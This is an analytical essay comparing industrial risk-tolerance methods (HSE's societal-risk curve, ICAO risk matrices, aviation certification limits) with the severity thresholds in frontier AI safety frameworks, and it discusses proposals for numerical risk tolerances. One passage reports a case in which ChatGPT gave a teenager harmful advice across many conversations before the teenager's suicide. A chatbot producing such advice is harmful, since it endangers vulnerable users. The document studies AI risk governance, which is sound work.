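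*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's example is a chemical works operating next to a housing estate. The American state AI laws use almost the same number of casualties but set no frequency.

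If a is 1, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. If a is 2, C is 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5. The table compares these two curves with a flat top category, which applies the 50-death limit however large the disaster is.

| Deaths | Flat top category | Curve with a = 1 | Curve with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
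| 5,000 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 50 million years |
| 5 million or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 500 million years | Once in 50 trillion years |

At 5,000 deaths, the flat category allows a chance of 2 in 10,000 a year. The curve allows 2 in a million if a is 1, which is 100 times lower, and 2 in 100 million if a is 2, which is 10,000 times lower.

### How steep the curve should be

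If *a* = 1, a regulator treats one disaster that kills 5,000 people as equal to a hundred that kill 50 each, because the total number of deaths is the same. If *a* = 2, the single disaster counts as much as ten thousand of the smaller ones. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a steep slope builds in an aversion to multiple deaths and favours designs that cannot cause very large accidents.

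This aversion has some justification. A disaster that killed 5,000 people in one town would overwhelm its hospitals and might leave nobody to run the town, while the same number of deaths spread over a hundred accidents in a hundred towns would not. But ten thousand accidents with 50 deaths each would kill half a million people, and few regulators would defend treating them as no worse than one accident that killed 5,000.

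HSE did not give a value for *a* in 2001. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a value of 1. It also said that recent research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight, and that inspectors should rely on the expected number of deaths.

HSE took the 50-death point from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An engineered epidemic is even less like an accident at a chemical works. Extending the formula that far can produce a limit like the one in the bottom row of the table, where 50 trillion years is more than 3,000 times the age of the universe.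 No evidence could ever show that a developer had met such a limit.

HSE's limit also applies to each site separately. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in the 2000s, and if all of them had been exactly at the limit, there would have been such an accident every three or four years on average. HSE estimated that about 50 sites were over the limit. It did not close them, because its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions on grounds of societal risk alone. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones as their plants wore out.

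Anyone writing a similar limit for AI would have to decide whether it applied to a model, a company or the whole industry. If twelve developers each had a limit of one disaster in 5,000 years, together they could cause one about every 417 years. Other industries have no standard answer. TÜV Rheinland finds that regulators' criteria for societal risk vary widely, and the consultants Burnup and Smith note that HSE's 2001 document sets clear boundaries for risk to one person but gives only guidance for risk to a group.

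### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that broad categories can lead a matrix to give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or even to rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found this reversal especially likely when severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because a manager who followed it would do worse than one who chose at random.

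ICAO's example matrix can produce such a reversal. Suppose an organisation sets the boundary between "remote" and "improbable" at once in 1,000 years (an invented figure) and compares two hazards:

| Hazard | Frequency | Cell | ICAO's example verdict | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 2 people | Once in 900 years | 3A | Intolerable | 0.002 |
| Kills 5,000 people | Once in 1,100 years | 2A | Tolerable | 4.5 |

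A manager who followed the matrix would stop the first activity and continue the second, even though the second has about 2,000 times as many expected deaths. Both outcomes are in category A, so the decisions differ only because the frequencies are slightly different.

More severity grades would help distinguish these hazards. On the scale in the UK's National Risk Register, they would score 1 and 5 for deaths, though that scale's top grade has no upper limit either.

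*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Cox's paper to support a related warning that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. A curve avoids broad severity grades, but it still needs an estimate of frequency, which may be poor.

### Harm that never reaches the line

A high top category has the opposite problem. Suppose AI models contribute to ten incidents a year that kill 40 people each. That is 400 deaths a year, but if nobody else is seriously hurt, no incident reaches the state laws' threshold of more than 50 casualties. An incident that kills 51 people once in 5,000 years is above the threshold, although it causes only about one death a century on average.

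Extending HSE's curve down to 40 deaths, with a = 1, would allow such an event once in 4,000 years. Ten events a year is 40,000 times that rate. An airline using ICAO's matrix would also find the risk intolerable, as it would any frequent outcome with multiple deaths.

A higher threshold leaves more harm below the top category. If OpenAI's "thousands" means at least 2,000 people in a single event, ten events a year with 1,900 deaths each would fall below its definition, though they would kill 19,000 people a year. OpenAI would certainly respond to the first of these events, but for reasons other than its definition of severe harm.

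Some harm below the thresholds has already happened. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate conversations, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They use the case to show that harm can build up over many conversations, whereas developers often test short ones. One death is below every threshold in the state laws and the developers' definitions, so other laws and product-safety policies have to cover it.

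### What "acceptable" means above the line

A threshold determines which risks to assess, but people still need a rule for accepting or refusing them. HSE describes several that regulators use. One is a fixed limit on risk that applies whatever the benefits. Another compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Regulators can also require the best available controls and accept whatever risk remains.

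Aircraft certification sets a fixed limit on how likely a failure condition in each severity class may be. If a catastrophic failure condition is far more likely than one in a billion per flight hour, the manufacturer cannot justify it by arguing that the aeroplane will be very useful.

OpenAI's advisers ask whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible, while "sufficiently" suggests that some remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not specify how much.

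In the Risk Reports it introduced with its February 2026 rewrite of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic weighs a model's risks against its benefits. It therefore has to consider what people would lose if it held the model back, which OpenAI's phrase leaves out. The drawback, which HSE identifies in decisions based only on costs and benefits, is that there is no upper limit on risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to save 100,000 lives through better medicines, but sees a 1 in 20 chance that it will help cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 50,000 lives, so the benefits outweigh the risk. A regulator with a fixed limit would refuse that risk however good the medicines were.

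HSE rules out the highest risks almost regardless of benefit and has companies weigh costs and benefits for lower risks.

Some developers also compare their models with those of competitors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the previous version, allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added beyond what competitors' models already posed.

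European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That works if the existing trains are safe. Among AI developers, the baseline can get worse with each release. If every new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the last one released by any company, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they all started from, even though no company accepted more than a 10 per cent increase at a time. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

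### Persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 and now relies on its usage rules and on investigations of users who run influence campaigns. The EU Code of Practice, published three months later, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

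OpenAI publishes its five criteria for tracking a risk, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it does not explain why the excluded risks fail them. Severity is a likely reason it excluded persuasion. Suppose a government uses a model to run 50,000 fake accounts and tips a close election. Nobody dies and the economic damage is hard to estimate, so the harm could be close to zero when measured in deaths, injuries and dollars.

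OpenAI's choice of unit excludes persuasion, so lowering the threshold would not bring it back. The election would fall below a limit of fifty deaths, or even one, just as it falls below a limit of thousands. The state laws have the same gap, while EU law avoids it by including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer should exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document its reasons. Developers probably could not exclude persuasion under this rule, since the experts who drafted the EU Code thought it serious enough to make compulsory. Most companies would also have trouble meeting the rule. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology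 company in the United Arab Emirates, gave more than a minimal explanation of what they had excluded. Google DeepMind was the only one whose framework covered manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, two days after classifying it as Critical for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

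In both aviation and frontier AI safety, the top severity category calls for stronger protection but does not ban the activity. Every airliner has possible failure conditions in the catastrophic class, and it flies because the manufacturer has made them rare enough.

The engineer would then ask how rare is rare enough, and OpenAI has no figure to give. Suppose criminals with unrestricted access would make 200 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people. That would mean one disaster every five years on average. If OpenAI's restrictions stopped 95 per cent of the attempts, there would be one every hundred years. (All of these numbers are invented.)

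One adviser might call a twentyfold reduction sufficient. Another might reply that HSE's curve, with the parameter a set to 1, would allow 2,000 deaths only once in 200,000 years. The comparison is rough because HSE did not design the curve for software, but the frequencies the two advisers would accept differ by a factor of 2,000, and both are compatible with the words "sufficiently minimize".

The 2023 framework was a little clearer on this point because it named the grade, medium, that restrictions had to bring the risk down to. The current framework grades a model's abilities but not the risk that remains after restrictions.

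A scale of abilities can run out of grades, just as a scale of deaths can. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a successor to Astra that could break into ten times as many well-protected systems would get the same classification as Astra. The framework would not require anything stricter unless OpenAI's advisers decided that it should.

### Arguments for and against a high bar

OpenAI's reason for a high bar is that the worst risks need the most attention. Another argument is that people can learn from less severe harms after they happen, but have to prevent the worst ones, such as engineered epidemics, without that experience. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, patients complain, journalists write about it and the developer can correct it within days. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why AI developers cannot rely on the gradual learning from accidents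 that made older industries safer.

A strict limit on top-category events might also be impossible to meet if the threshold for that category is low. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 100 million used it each year to help kill two people, it would contribute to five events a year that are catastrophic by aviation's definition. A regulator who applied aviation's limits would have to ban the chatbot, even though almost everyone uses it harmlessly, and would probably have to ban search engines as well.

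Critics object that outsiders cannot easily check the "other policies" that are supposed to cover smaller harms, and they can hold this view without wanting aviation's limits for chatbots. Under SB 53, a large developer risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework for catastrophic risks, but not if it breaks an internal rule on, say, political persuasion. A developer that moves a risk from the framework to an internal policy therefore no longer faces that penalty for breaking its rules on that risk, even if the same staff continue to work on it.

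Another objection is that a high threshold works only if people know in advance which dangers are large. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve companies had committed to search for unknown risks. Eight scored zero, and the other four scored 10 per cent. An airline can still notice a danger it failed to predict, because it grades near-collisions and overloaded crews as well as crashes. A developer that assesses only severe harm has to identify such dangers in advance, from theory.

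The two sides disagree mainly about whether harms below the top category are adequately managed, and less about how high the threshold for that category should be. This is partly a factual question, and a developer could answer most of the criticism by naming the rule that covers ten incidents a year with 40 deaths each, the manager responsible, and the point at which it would refuse to accept the risk.

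### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, was an early proposal to put a number on acceptable AI risk. It distinguishes a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack with a given cost.

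They do not want companies to release or withhold models on the basis of this number alone, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend using it to set the capability thresholds:

- The company decides how much risk is acceptable.
- It models how a particular ability could lead to harm.
- It works out at which level of ability the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
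- It then tests for that ability and relies mainly on the test results.

With this method, an outsider could ask why a threshold is at a particular level and get an answer in terms of harm. Koessler and colleagues expect a number to discourage motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and to help companies spend their safety budgets consistently, but they admit that it could tempt a company to produce artificially low estimates. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these decisions.

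Campos and colleagues want a developer to commit to a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it will not exceed, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. While severity is hard to measure, the developer could instead set a numerical limit on the probability of a described event. Their example is a limit of a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

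That example is only an illustration, and it is very permissive. Ten per cent a year is 500 times HSE's limit for 50 deaths, although damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone. Multiplying probability by severity is also equivalent to setting a at 1 on the societal-risk curve, because one disaster with 5,000 deaths then counts as much as a hundred with 50 deaths each. Anyone who thinks very large disasters are worse than their death tolls alone imply would need a steeper rule.

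The tolerance determines how strong the safeguards must be. If a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, and a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 50 chance, the safeguards have to stop 95 per cent of the risk. If the next model would create a 1 in 10 chance, they have to stop 99 per cent. A developer that cannot achieve this has to limit the model's abilities. Campos and colleagues think this will often happen because few safeguards exist against the most severe risks. They too would prefer a regulator to choose the tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft.

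Stelling and colleagues turned this proposal into 65 criteria and scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored 10 per cent on that criterion because it defined severe harm with numbers but did not make clear what probability it would accept.

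The evaluators who gave these scores worked for SaferAI, the organisation behind the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and some of the same people wrote both papers. A low score therefore partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's method. The evaluators disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored what companies had promised in writing, not what they did, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite. Still, a reader can check the finding about probability without trusting the scores, by looking for a number in each framework.

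The companies would not solve this problem by copying one another's best practices. A developer that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 75 per cent for governance but only 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but that good methods for estimating AI risk may not exist yet.

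Ziosi and colleagues, most of them at universities and research institutes, treat numerical limits as an unsolved problem and deliberately propose no solution. They object that a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out what makes it likely, such as how many people want to cause it. They also ask how a developer should combine several risks. If a model has five independent ways to cause a disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total chance is about 1 in 2,000 a year. Each risk could be below its own limit while the model as a whole was too dangerous. AI developers have not agreed on a limit for total risk like the one Britain's aviation authority divided among Concorde's failure conditions.

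### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain

The main objection to all of these proposals is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. There are no records of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate a rate. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's results, and that loss of control has no relevant history.

Researchers have tried to make the estimates easier by breaking an attack into steps and judging each one separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that has produced nine such models for cyberattacks. Splitting an attack into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the errors can multiply. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of six steps by a factor of two, their final estimate will be 64 times too high.

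One reply is that a rough estimate can still settle a decision when the limit lies outside the range of estimates. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. If the limit is 1 in a million, the model exceeds it on both estimates, and the developer does not need to know which expert is right. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the decision depends on which expert is right.

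Campos and colleagues reply that developers already accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards. If developers leave out the number, they still make that judgement, but it is hard for others to examine. An adviser who decides that a risk is "sufficiently" small must have some idea of its size, even if only a feeling that the bad outcome will not happen.

This reply is a convincing argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for strict limits. A company under pressure to release a model could change a doubtful estimate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000 to pass a limit of 1 in 1,000, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. A commercial decision would then appear to rest on a measurement. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. HSE similarly told its inspectors to treat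 calculated societal risks at chemical sites as an indication of the level and not as absolute values.

When the limit lies inside the range of estimates, someone has to decide which estimate to use. OpenAI is already cautious about abilities, since it may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule that out. The same approach to probabilities would mean using the higher credible estimate. In the example of the two experts, a developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would have to act on the estimate of 1 in 100, by adding safeguards or waiting, until it had better evidence.
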